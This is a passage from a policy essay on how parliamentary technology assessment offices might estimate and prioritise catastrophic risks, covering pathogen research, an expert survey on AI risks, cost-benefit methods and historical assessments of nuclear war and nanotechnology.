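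Fouchier's figure has the same weakness as Mangano's. It multiplies several small probabilities, which is valid only if the precautions fail independently, and a badly run laboratory might neglect all of them. If there is a one in a thousand chance that his reasoning is wrong, and the true risk is then the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, 0.01 per cent, the overall risk is about 10⁻⁷ per year. That is thousands of times higher than his estimate but a thousand times lower than their figure. If the chance that he is wrong is 10 per cent, the overall risk is 10⁻⁵. Inspectors could therefore usefully investigate how far to trust the argument from special precautions.

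In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. The National Institutes of Health then commissioned an independent assessment from a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, according to NSABB (2016), the federal advisory board on biosecurity, which advised on the design. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, explained that his team had compared modified pathogens with natural ones and measured the *change* in risk. Too much of the accident data was missing for a reliable absolute figure. A comparison partly avoids this problem, because if both kinds of work have the same infection rate *r*, it cancels out:

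(r × spread of modified virus × deaths) ÷ (r × spread of natural virus × deaths)

This was a sensible way to use poor data, but it could not settle the argument between Lipsitch and Fouchier, which was largely about *r*.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* nonetheless takes an absolute figure from the assessment, a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent yearly chance that an accident in US research causes a pandemic. It doubles this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies by four on the assumption that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States, which gives 0.016 to 0.8 per cent worldwide. The assessors also suggested that an outbreak of natural influenza from a laboratory could kill between 4 million and 80 million people. For US accidents alone, multiplying the two low figures and then the two high figures gives an expected loss of 80 to 80,000 deaths a year.

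Outsiders had little chance to check Gryphon Scientific's report before the advisory board met. Klotz (2015) had less than a month to read roughly a thousand pages, so *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* examines only the chapter on accidents. Accident records also leave out deliberate harm. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, a review of known incidents, describes the accident risk as clear but small and the risk from weapons development as hard to quantify.

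The government made its rules without agreeing on a probability. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that officials ended the pause in December 2017 and introduced a framework for deciding which projects to fund. The framework covers enhanced pathogens that are "likely" to be highly transmissible and highly virulent, so a reviewer can apply it without calculating the chance of a pandemic. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready.

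### Asking experts about AI

There is no accident record for a global catastrophe caused by AI, and no natural experiment like the Moon. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a Delphi survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, run in three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey divided AI risks into 24 areas. For each area they knew about, experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

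The experts did this twice, first assuming that organisations and governments would add no new AI-specific precautions, and then assuming that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective ones. Under the first assumption, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent in 18 of the 24 areas. The table lists the five areas with the highest expected severity.

| Risk area | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions (95% interval) | With pragmatic precautions |
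|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

In these figures, "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an equivalent harm of another kind, such as the global loss of privacy. The rating scale published by MIT FutureTech covers ten kinds of harm, and experts were told to use whichever was worst. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, but it was not a global catastrophe in the sense that concerns Price or Bostrom. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much higher threshold (800 million deaths, in one case) produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. The tournaments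 also had different participants, so the definition may not explain the whole difference, but an assessor who quoted "21.5 per cent" without the definition would badly mislead a legislator.

Another problem is that three features of the sample probably push the estimates up. The respondents were specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting, some had volunteered, and they rated only areas in which they claimed expertise. For some areas only 34 people answered. An average also hides disagreement, since a mean of 20 per cent could come from a panel that all said 20 per cent, or from one in which a fifth were certain of catastrophe and the rest ruled it out. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts differed most over the extreme outcomes.

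The ranking is not much more reliable. The top five areas have average severity scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so they are practically tied. When all the experts each chose the three risks that worried them most, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity.

The short horizon is an advantage because the forecasts can be checked in 2030. The panel's average estimates were at least 10 per cent in each of 18 areas, which implies that about two or more areas should reach the threshold by then if nobody takes new precautions. This expected number is the same even if the risks are linked, although linked risks could easily produce none or several. If no area reaches the threshold, that will be some evidence that the panel was too gloomy, but weaker evidence about extinction, which these experts were not asked to estimate separately.

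### What an assessor can report

Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods behind such estimates in *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards* (2020). They compared the methods on rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use for researchers with few resources, and value for communication and policy. They found no single best method, but complained that people in the field often quote figures from poor versions of a method when better versions exist.

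Their criteria help explain why an office cannot simply pick the most rigorous method. The collider bounds are the most rigorous of the estimates above, but a POST fellow could not check them, and few other dangers come with billions of years of natural evidence. Accident counts are easier to check, but they only help with disasters that resemble smaller, more common accidents. Experts can give an opinion on any risk, even when nobody has the knowledge to support one.

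A single number is reasonable when the outcome is well defined and there is a relevant record, as with asteroid impacts. Otherwise, readers may trust it more than the evidence justifies. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent could find no calculation that might have produced this figure, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made it up. An office that reports a very small probability from a theoretical argument should at least say that the probability holds only if the argument is sound, and how many independent arguments support it.

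For pathogen research, a range represents the uncertainty better than a single figure, provided the report names the inputs that make the range so wide. A legislator who learns that the answer depends mainly on infection rates in well-run laboratories can ask for better records. Comparing the risks of two experiments is often safer than giving a figure or a range, because some of the unknowns cancel out. However, a comparison does not establish how large either risk is. One experiment may be ten times as risky as another when both risks are negligible or both are intolerable. When the office has no basis even for a comparison, it can describe how the catastrophe might happen and say that it has no estimate of the probability. It then needs another way to decide, as part of screening, whether the possibility deserves more work.

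Better evidence would narrow some of these disputes. Nobody can observe a rate of once in 33 billion years, but laboratories could test the separate steps of Fouchier's argument by recording every infection and near miss, along with the hours worked and the precautions in force. Forecasters can build a track record on smaller AI incidents long before anyone could score a forecast of extinction. For theoretical arguments, Kent proposed in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that one team should make the case for safety while another tries to find flaws in it. Researchers could also count how many old safety reviews later turned out to contain a serious mistake, which would replace the guess of one in a thousand with a measured rate. They could not measure the chance of disaster once a safety argument has failed, so assessors would still have to rely on judgement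 for that half of the formula.

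## How much weight a catastrophe should get against ordinary effects

An office with a usable estimate of a catastrophe's probability still has to decide how much time to give it compared with, say, job losses or air pollution. Some philosophers worry that consistent reasoning would lead the office to give the catastrophe all of its time. Economists usually put a price on the deaths and compare it with the cost of preventing them. On that approach, governments should probably spend a good deal more on prevention than they do, though nowhere near everything they have.

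### Munthe's black hole

*The Black Hole Challenge* (Munthe, 2019) starts from the everyday problem that decision-makers always lack some relevant facts and have to choose between deciding now and finding out more first. The "price of precaution" is what they must accept in order to find out more, including the cost of the research, any risks it creates, and the benefits people miss while they wait. Institutions often set a rule for how much evidence is enough, such as what a regulator requires before it licenses a drug. The rule may be somewhat arbitrary, but at some point reaching a decision matters more than becoming more certain about it.

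This reasoning seems to fail when the harm is human extinction. No delay is as bad as extinction, so there is always a reason to do one more study. Munthe compares such a risk to a black hole, because it would pull in all the time and money people could have used for other things.

Munthe also compares it to Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to go to church. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who takes existential risks seriously, had three replies. The first was that religions make incompatible demands, so the wager supports none of them. Munthe answers that people can imagine just as many different catastrophes. The second was that the evidence for damnation is much poorer than the evidence for some existential risks. Munthe answers that somebody still has to decide how much evidence is enough, which was the original problem. The third was that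 he wants only a moderate amount of research, and Munthe asks what justifies moderation if the stakes are so high. Häggström's point about evidence seems stronger than Munthe allows, since an office can give a well-documented danger priority over an imaginary one without setting an exact cut-off.

Munthe suggests two ways to limit how much is given up for precaution. One is to look for an option that is "good enough". Suppose a new farm biotechnology would reduce pesticide use but has uncertain ecological effects. A government could allow it at once, ban it forever, or delay it to run one of eight increasingly expensive research programmes. If the fifth programme is the cheapest that is good enough, choosing a cheaper one is irresponsible and choosing a more expensive one is hard to justify.

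"Good enough" is hard to define. If it means a reasonable compromise between the available options, the threat of extinction outweighs everything else, and the compromise is to spend everything on preventing it. Munthe therefore prefers an absolute standard, under which society need not give up clean drinking water or the fight against antibiotic resistance to pay for an escape to another solar system. He admits that nobody has worked out this standard. His examples rule out absurd extremes, but an office can't use them to decide whether to spend two weeks or two years on engineered pathogens.

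Munthe's other suggestion is to fix the end and exit points before the work begins. He believes that people are reluctant to start an ambitious project without a concrete plan, and equally reluctant to stop once they have started. He cites no studies for this and relies on readers to think of examples, which most of them can probably do. The limits can be a little arbitrary, because they only have to work reasonably well. Munthe finds this approach slightly more promising.

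Setting an end point suits assessment offices, which already work to deadlines, but a team could stop just as the evidence is getting worse. Because Munthe's end points are conditional, a team could write down in advance both the date it will stop and the findings that would make it continue.

A deadline limits only a single study, so an office could still study one catastrophe after another indefinitely. But precautions have diminishing returns, which weakens the case for giving catastrophes priority. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, imagine a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1 per cent. Safer research would halve the first chance, and monitoring waterways and wastewater would halve the second.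 Either measure alone would cut the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would cut it by only another 0.25. If the loss is finite, at some point the next million pounds does more good in a hospital. Finding that point requires putting a monetary value on a life, which governments already do.

### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is based on what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, as the US Consumer Product Safety Commission explains in a Federal Register notice (2026). If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This figure isn't the price of a particular person's life or the amount someone would accept to be killed.

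Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or by observing what they pay for smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

Now take an event that would kill all 330 million US residents, and a programme that cuts its probability by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000:

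330,000,000 × 0.001 = 330,000 expected lives saved

330,000 × $10 million = $3.3 trillion

This calculation leaves out people abroad and people born later. However, it stretches the method by applying it to a risk ten times larger than those often used in the studies. It assumes that an average American would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 risk, which comes to $40,000 for a family of four.

Shulman and Thornley's own calculation is more cautious. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and start from published estimates that imply a risk of about 1.85 per cent over a decade of such a catastrophe from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI. They propose precautions including prototype vaccines, better laboratory safety, changes to nuclear alert procedures and AI safety research. They expect the whole set to cost the US less than $400 billion over ten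 years, or about $120 per resident per year.

They assume that these precautions would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of the up to 9 billion people alive, the precautions would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Even if all the benefit arrives at the end of the decade and the government discounts it by 7 per cent a year, it is worth $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive today, so the benefit to them alone ($517 billion) exceeds the cost.

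The weak point in Shulman and Thornley's argument is the assumption that the precautions would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the evidence about ours, and claim that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, but they don't derive either figure. To achieve a reduction of 0.1 points, the precautions would have to remove about a twentieth of the risk if it is 1.85 per cent, but more than half if it is ten times lower. On their cautious assumptions, the spending stops paying for itself if the reduction is below about 0.06 percentage points.

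The parts of the programme also differ greatly. Nearly all the itemised money, about $300 billion, would go on pandemics, and this part has the best support because it doesn't depend on extinction. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the precautions would cost each year. The nuclear and AI measures would cost at most $10 billion each, so each would have to reduce the risk by only about 1 in 65,000 to justify its cost. The case for these cheaper measures is therefore much less sensitive to the 0.1 than the case for the whole programme.

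### When the reduction is tiny or unknown

If the programme in the simple example reduced the risk by only a thousandth as much, it would save 330 lives in expectation, worth $3.3 billion. That could still justify a new treaty inspectorate, but not $400 billion of spending. The calculation gives a sensible answer in both cases, provided somebody knows how much the programme reduces the risk.

Often nobody does. An analyst can then work backwards from the cost to the smallest reduction that would justify it, which economists call break-even analysis. Saving all 330 million residents would be worth $3.3 quadrillion, so dividing the cost by this figure gives the required reduction:

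| Cost of the measure | Smallest reduction in risk that justifies it |
|---|---|
| $400 billion | About 1 in 8,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 3.3 million |
| $1 million | 1 in 3.3 billion |

This calculation works best for expensive measures. Experts can at least argue about whether a $400 billion programme would prevent a catastrophe in one case out of 8,000. A cheap measure might need to reduce the risk by only 1 in 3.3 billion, which experts can't distinguish from no reduction, or even from a slight increase, since a precaution against one danger can easily make another worse. Almost any story about how a cheap measure might help would then be enough for it to pass. Munthe's black hole therefore returns on a small scale, and an office needs some evidence that a measure works before it does the calculation.

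### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Writing about climate change in 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that even this arithmetic fails for some catastrophes because the expected loss has no limit. His "dismal theorem" combines an assumption about probabilities with one about how much people need money when they have very little.

Analysts use a limited record to estimate how widely outcomes vary, so they are unsure about extremes the record doesn't contain. Allowing for this uncertainty gives the probabilities a heavy tail, meaning they fall slowly as outcomes get worse. Economists also assume that an extra pound is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. In a common version of this assumption, if someone's consumption fell to a tenth of today's level, an extra pound would be worth 100 times as much to them, and if it fell to a hundredth, 10,000 times as much.

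Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, a 1 in 10,000 chance that it falls to a hundredth, and so on, with the probability falling tenfold at each step. To work out what it is worth to save a pound for the future, the analyst multiplies each probability by the value of a pound in that outcome:

- a tenth: 0.001 × 100 = 0.1
- a hundredth: 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1
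- a thousandth: 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10

If each worse outcome is a hundred times as harmful as the one before and a tenth as likely, it adds ten times as much to the expected harm, and the total grows without limit. If each were instead a thousandth as likely as the one before, the contributions would be 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and the total would stay below 0.12. Data can seldom show how quickly the probabilities fall, because the outcomes that matter most have never happened.

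William Nordhaus replied that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of probabilities, but that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. The tail has to be heavy enough, and the value of a pound has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that people would give up almost everything to remove a minute chance of extinction, and they plainly don't behave that way. Nordhaus added that governments can change course as they learn, so a climate catastrophe would require both bad luck with the climate and a long failure of policy. This argument about changing course is fair for a danger that develops over decades, but much weaker for an engineered pandemic that spreads in weeks.

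Setting a worst possible outcome makes the sum finite, as Weitzman recognised, but the sum then depends on which outcome the analyst chooses. In the example above, the sum is about 11 if consumption can't fall below a thousandth of today's level and about 11,000 if it can fall to a millionth.

An office that counts only deaths among people now alive avoids this problem, because no disaster can kill more than 8 billion of them. But its expected loss might still depend mostly on an extreme outcome whose probability is a guess. If so, the office should show how the total changes with different guesses.

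### Adding future generations

The number of lives at stake is no longer limited to 8 billion once the calculation includes people who might live later. If only living people count, a technology that saves 2,000 lives is acceptable when its chance of killing everyone is below 1 in 4 million. That threshold falls to 1 in 5 trillion if the calculation includes 10¹⁶ future people, one of the lower estimates in the literature that Cremer and Kemp criticise. No safety review could establish that the chance is that low, given how often careful arguments turn out to contain mistakes.

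Counting the distant future makes the stakes enormous but doesn't always make the choice clearer. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, note that if there is any chance that humanity could go on to produce infinite value, preventing its extinction arguably has infinite expected value. They also point out that the effects of smaller losses might last. If saving one life today has effects that continue for a billion years, a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing extinction is no longer obviously better than saving that life.

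Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't base policy on the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. Many people reject that premise. A voter can care a great deal about the climate her grandchildren will live in, because she expects them to exist, without thinking that failing to create trillions of strangers wrongs anybody. A policy based on the premise would also demand too much of people now alive. In principle, it could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, and a government that tried this would soon lose an election.

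Officials gain little from helping people who can't yet vote, but some have taken future generations seriously. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy is said to have told a friend that the decisions would be easy if it weren't for the people who hadn't lived yet.

Ordinary voters may be open to persuasion too. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 per cent of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when respondents supposed that future life would be much better than life today. But respondents did not have to choose between preventing extinction and other things they value, such as their pensions.

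Shulman and Thornley suggest, as a compromise, that governments count whatever present citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations, as they already do for some other moral commitments. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each a year, that would support spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could shelter and later rebuild. An assessment office could report such a sum without taking a position on the moral status of people who don't exist yet.

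### What official guidance tells analysts to do

Robinson writes in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that American agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993. The main instructions for these assessments are in the Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-4. The Biden administration replaced the 2003 version in November 2023, and the Trump administration rescinded the new version in early 2025. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* confirms that the 2003 text is back in force.

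The 2003 circular has no special method for global catastrophes. It calls for a formal analysis of uncertainty in the largest rules, and recommends a break-even calculation when analysts can't put a value on an important benefit. It also tells analysts to discount future effects at 3 and 7 per cent a year, whereas the 2023 version set a default of 2 per cent. Preventing a million deaths a century from now counts the same as preventing about 138,000 today at 2 per cent, 52,000 at 3 per cent and 1,150 at 7 per cent. The 2003 circular allows a further calculation at a lower rate when a rule has important effects on later generations, but an analyst who uses only 7 per cent will give a distant catastrophe almost no weight.

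Some recent decisions have made American practice less favourable to large estimates of benefit. In February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew 2024 guidance that valued a child's life at twice an adult's, partly because the evidence came from only four studies and partly because the higher value could look like a way to inflate benefits. An office that used the highest available estimate of a catastrophe's probability would invite the same suspicion.

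In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of its air pollution rules. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that the agency thought the figures conveyed too much certainty. It would still quantify the reductions in emissions. Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reported that a lung specialist was worried about the consequences for health. The harm from air pollution is far better documented than the harm from any global catastrophe, so an agency that finds those figures too uncertain would be unlikely to accept Shulman and Thornley's. But if the costs appear in dollars and the benefits don't, busy readers may assume the benefits are zero.

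The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, includes catastrophic risk in its discount rate. The risk accounts for 1 percentage point of the standard rate of 3.5 per cent a year, and covers the chance that some upheaval wipes out a project's benefits or changes them beyond recognition. This makes sense for a bridge, which is worth less if a disaster may destroy it, but makes little sense for a project meant to prevent the disaster, because the danger then lowers the value placed on preventing it. The rate falls for effects more than 30 years away. In 2025 the Treasury promised to commission an independent review of the discount rate.

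These documents bind departments and regulators but not parliamentary offices. An office that wants ministers to act on its figures would still do well to present them in the form departments use, along with a second set calculated at a different discount rate.

### Three rules for dividing an office's effort

Appraisal guidance is about how to spend public money, but an office also has to allocate its limited staff time. It could do this according to expected loss, by using a precautionary threshold, or by reserving a fixed share for catastrophic risks.

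An office that went by expected loss would choose the studies expected to prevent the most harm. These may not be studies of the largest risks because, as Baum and Barrett note, there may be few good opportunities to reduce a large risk. Suppose some research has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills 80 million people, for an expected loss of 800 lives. A study with a 1 per cent chance of persuading the government to halve that risk would save 4 expected lives. A study of air pollution with a 5 per cent chance of preventing 200 deaths would save 10, so it would come first. But if the chance of a pandemic is 1 in 1,000, the pandemic study would save 400. Estimates for pathogen research vary at least this much, so the ranking would often depend on which estimate the office chose.

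A precautionary threshold avoids the multiplication. The office might study every technology that could credibly kill, for example, 1 per cent of humanity. This rule is easy to explain and to apply equally to all technologies, but it does not limit the number of studies. A minimum probability would limit them, though Munthe considers such cut-offs arbitrary. They are also easy to evade. If the office ignores any risk below one in a million, it will study none of ten laboratories that each carry a risk of one in 2 million, even though their combined risk is five times the limit.

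Under a fixed share, the office reserves part of its programme for catastrophic risk and spends neither more nor less. This is the closest to Munthe's pre-set limits. Within the share, the office can compare options using Baum and Barrett's formula for cost-effectiveness:

(probability without the action − probability with it) × severity ÷ cost

If every option concerns an equally severe catastrophe, the severity doesn't affect how the options rank. A measure that cuts the probability by 2 in a million for £100,000 is better value than one that cuts it by 3 in a million for £300,000, whether 8 billion lives would be lost or 10¹⁶. Risk reduction per pound can't be used to compare a catastrophe with unemployment, so the office must first fix the share given to catastrophic risk.

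The fixed share looks the most workable for choosing topics. Parties that disagree about the value of future people can still bargain over one study in twelve, and each knows the most it can lose. A threshold could help decide which technologies compete for the reserved place. Expected loss is more useful afterwards, when a study recommends spending public money and a minister wants to know what the money would buy.

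The share could easily be too small. TAB chooses about 12 topics every 18 months, so with one place per round it would need seven and a half years to study five dangerous technologies. AI, for one, will probably need to be studied sooner than that.

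## What assessors have done when catastrophe was raised

A few earlier studies give some idea of what an assessment office could usefully write about catastrophes if it set aside part of its programme for them. Physicists and outside consultants did most of the work on the collider and pathogen reviews, so those reviews are weak evidence about assessment offices. The best example from an office is an American study of nuclear war. The evidence on nanotechnology, mirror life and AI is patchier. In each case it helps to know who raised the danger, what the assessors did, what they concluded and what happened next.

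### Nuclear war on commission

In 1975 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to check surprisingly low estimates of the deaths from a limited nuclear war, which had come from James Schlesinger, the defence secretary. The OTA found that his department had made unreasonable assumptions, and the department revised its estimates, according to a Physics Today news report, *An assessment of the effects of nuclear war* (October 1979). The OTA's advisers recommended a fuller study, which the committee requested in 1978. The senators hoped to have it when the new Congress began in January 1979, but the OTA published *The Effects of Nuclear War* that May.

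The team described several hypothetical attacks and worked out each one for both a Soviet attack on the United States and an American attack on the Soviet Union. The smallest was a single weapon over Detroit or Leningrad. Estimated deaths ranged from 220,000 to 2.5 million, depending on the weapons, weather and time of day. The table gives estimates of early deaths for the larger attacks. The Soviet figures in the last row come from Physics Today.

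| Attack | Deaths in the United States | Deaths in the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Ten missiles at oil refineries | About 5 million | About 1 million |
| Missile silos, with or without bomber and submarine bases | Over 1 million, up to 20 million | Over 1 million, possibly more than 10 million |
| Military and economic targets, using a large part of the arsenal | 70 million to 160 million | 50 million to 100 million |

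American deaths were higher mainly because Soviet warheads were larger and more Americans lived near the targets. For the two largest attacks, the OTA took its figures from existing calculations by government agencies, and it reported the whole range. Most of the gap between 70 million and 160 million came from different assumptions about where people would be and how well they could shelter from fallout.

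The OTA was unusually frank about what these numbers left out. It distinguished three kinds of uncertainty:

- Some estimates depended on details that nobody could know in advance, such as the wind, the season and the exact aim of the missiles.
- Some effects were certain to happen, but nobody could calculate their size. These included fires, disease and the shortage of doctors and housing.
- Some effects were only possible, and their likelihood was as unknown as their size. Among these were a long economic collapse, major epidemics and irreversible ecological change.

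The OTA's first finding was that the effects nobody could calculate were at least as important as those it had tried to calculate. One was what it called a race for survival, in which survivors had to raise production enough to cover consumption and the wear on their machines before the remaining stocks ran out. If a country had 100 units in stock, used 90 a year and could make only 60, it would have a little over three years to close the gap. The OTA could not predict whether survivors would succeed, because the result depended as much on social organisation as on physical damage. To give senators a clearer picture of life afterwards, it commissioned a short story about Charlottesville, Virginia, which is not bombed in the story but suffers as the economy around it collapses.

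The OTA explained how things could get worse and said where its knowledge ran out, but it didn't give a probability of nuclear war or of the end of civilisation. Grunwald and Hansson later recommended something close to this. The OTA had an easier task than an office assessing a new technology, because everyone already knew that nuclear weapons existed.

The study was meant as background for the Senate's debate on SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The Senate never ratified the treaty, so the study's effect is hard to judge. The earlier check on Schlesinger's figures had a narrower aim and a much clearer result.

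### The smoke

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) missed what many scientists now regard as the most dangerous effect of a large nuclear war. On the environment, it mostly repeated the conclusions of a 1975 National Academy of Sciences report. In a short chapter on incalculable effects, it said that irreversible damage was possible but that scientists did not understand the processes well enough to estimate how likely it was. The OTA was less worried than the academy about the ozone layer. The academy had thought that a war might destroy 30 to 70 per cent of the ozone, but by 1979 newer chemistry suggested that serious damage would take 1,000 or more explosions well above a megaton, or possibly explosions at high altitude. Both superpowers were also replacing their biggest warheads with smaller ones.

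In 1982 two atmospheric chemists, Paul Crutzen and John Birks, pointed out that burning cities and forests would put a huge amount of smoke into the air. The following year five other scientists published a model of the whole sequence, from war to fires, smoke, blocked sunlight and falling temperatures. In one scenario, explosions totalling only 100 megatons cooled the Earth's surface by 20 to 40°C, and temperatures took months to recover. The five scientists called this "nuclear winter". Critics noted that the model used annual average temperatures and treated the planet as either all land or all ocean, which left out the heat that oceans give to the land. But the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the theory in 1984 and found severe cooling plausible.

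The OTA estimated that a full nuclear exchange could kill more than 250 million people in the two countries, roughly 6 per cent of the world's population at the time. It also estimated that worldwide fallout from the attack on the United States alone would cause between 900,000 and 9 million cancer deaths elsewhere. But if smoke ruined harvests across the northern hemisphere, people in countries that took no part in the war could starve.

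GAO's *Nuclear Winter* (1986), a review for Congress, remarks that neither the academy's 1975 report nor the one from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) dealt substantively with long-term environmental effects. That is a little harsh on the OTA, which had listed both fires and irreversible ecological change among the effects it could not calculate. Nuclear winter links the two, but the OTA put them on separate lists and did not connect them. The list of effects attached to the committee's letter, which the OTA reprinted, may have contributed, since a checklist helps a team remember known dangers but is not much use for finding new ones. The list covered blast, fire, infection, several kinds of radiation damage and burst dams, but not smoke or the climate.

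More expertise might not have helped either. The OTA's advisory panel included the head of atmospheric analysis and prediction at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, and the academy's own specialists had considered dust in 1975 and thought its effect on the climate would be fairly small. The case therefore gives little support for moving the work to a specialised body, at least one that would only add more experts on the same question. Crutzen and Birks wrote for an environmental journal that had commissioned a series of studies on nuclear war. That is some reason to pay for outside work without first fixing the list of effects to study.

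For its more modest review, GAO read the literature and interviewed scientists and policy analysts. It concluded that nuclear winter was a plausible theory with large uncertainties about the fires, the smoke and the climate models, and that there was no consensus on changing defence policy. (GAO also says that the academy had estimated a temperature drop of 50 to 77°F, but these figures appear to be thermometer readings of 10 and 25°C converted to Fahrenheit. A drop of 10 to 25°C would be 18 to 45°F.) The White House science office complained that merely discussing the policy implications gave the theory more credit than it deserved. GAO disagreed and kept the discussion, though it did not take a side.

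Congress authorised another study in 2021. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) left out fallout and found major uncertainties at every stage between the explosions and their effects on the environment. Nearly 40 years after GAO's review, there was still no reliable single estimate to give legislators. The report recommended that US agencies support systematic comparisons of the models.

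### Nanotechnology and "grey goo"

The fear about nanotechnology came from the futurist Eric Drexler, who warned in *Engines of Creation* in 1986 that tiny machines able to copy themselves might run out of control. People came to call the result "grey goo". Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, revived the idea in *Wired* in 2000, as the science journalist Roger Highfield recounted in the *Spectator*. Then the Prince of Wales commented on nanotechnology, and newspapers ran headlines about robots devouring the planet.

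Official assessors in Europe responded by looking mainly at nearer-term risks. In March 2004 the European Commission's health and consumer protection department held a two-day workshop in Brussels for 17 invited experts, including Nordmann and, through a written contribution, Dupuy. The department asked about risks to health and the environment within the next three to five years. In the Commission's *Nanotechnologies* (2004), the experts put engineered nanomachines "probably beyond" that period and concentrated on nanoparticles, some of which were already being sold in cosmetics and other products.

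The experts were more concerned about free particles, which can move around the body, than about particles fixed in a solid material. Some nanoparticles can cross from the blood into the brain under certain conditions. The experts all agreed that nobody could predict a nanoparticle's harmful effects from the known toxicity of the same substance in bulk. They could identify hazards but had too little data on doses and exposure to complete a risk assessment.

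The workshop considered five responses, from doing nothing to a moratorium, and favoured using existing laws and amending them where necessary. The experts' twelve recommendations included a naming system for nanomaterials, more toxicity tests and the containment of free engineered nanoparticles until their possible hazards had been dealt with. Two participants also sketched a way for regulators to rank products by hazard. If a manufacturer could not supply some of the data, the regulator would assume the worst, and the product would stay near the top of the list until the data arrived. This is a sensible incentive for particles, which a laboratory can test, but it would keep grey goo at the top of the list indefinitely, because nobody can collect data on an imaginary machine.

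In Britain, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering were carrying out a joint study for the government. Many participants at one of its workshops thought that self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). Others wanted more research on the hazards of nanotubes and other nanoparticles. The final report, published in July 2004, discussed the robots in a short annex and recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances. This part of the advice became law when the European Union later required manufacturers to label nanomaterials in cosmetics, though another report may have prompted the change.

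Drexler himself came to regret the grey goo scare, complaining in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that it had diverted attention from serious issues, much as Nordmann complained about human enhancement. He and Chris Phoenix had argued that machines that don't copy themselves would be a simpler way to manufacture things, so nobody had an incentive to do the difficult work of building a runaway replicator. This is reassuring about companies and accidents, but much less so about somebody who wants to do harm, since that person would want a replicator that runs away.

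The assessors look right in hindsight. No such machine has appeared, and the toxicity of particles was a real problem that people could work on. But the British and European experts set grey goo aside for different reasons. The British experts judged it "probably impossible", a claim about physics that others can check and that, if true, will stay true. The European experts set it aside as "beyond the next five years", the period the Commission had asked about. That reason would also have excluded a real catastrophe expected in year six.

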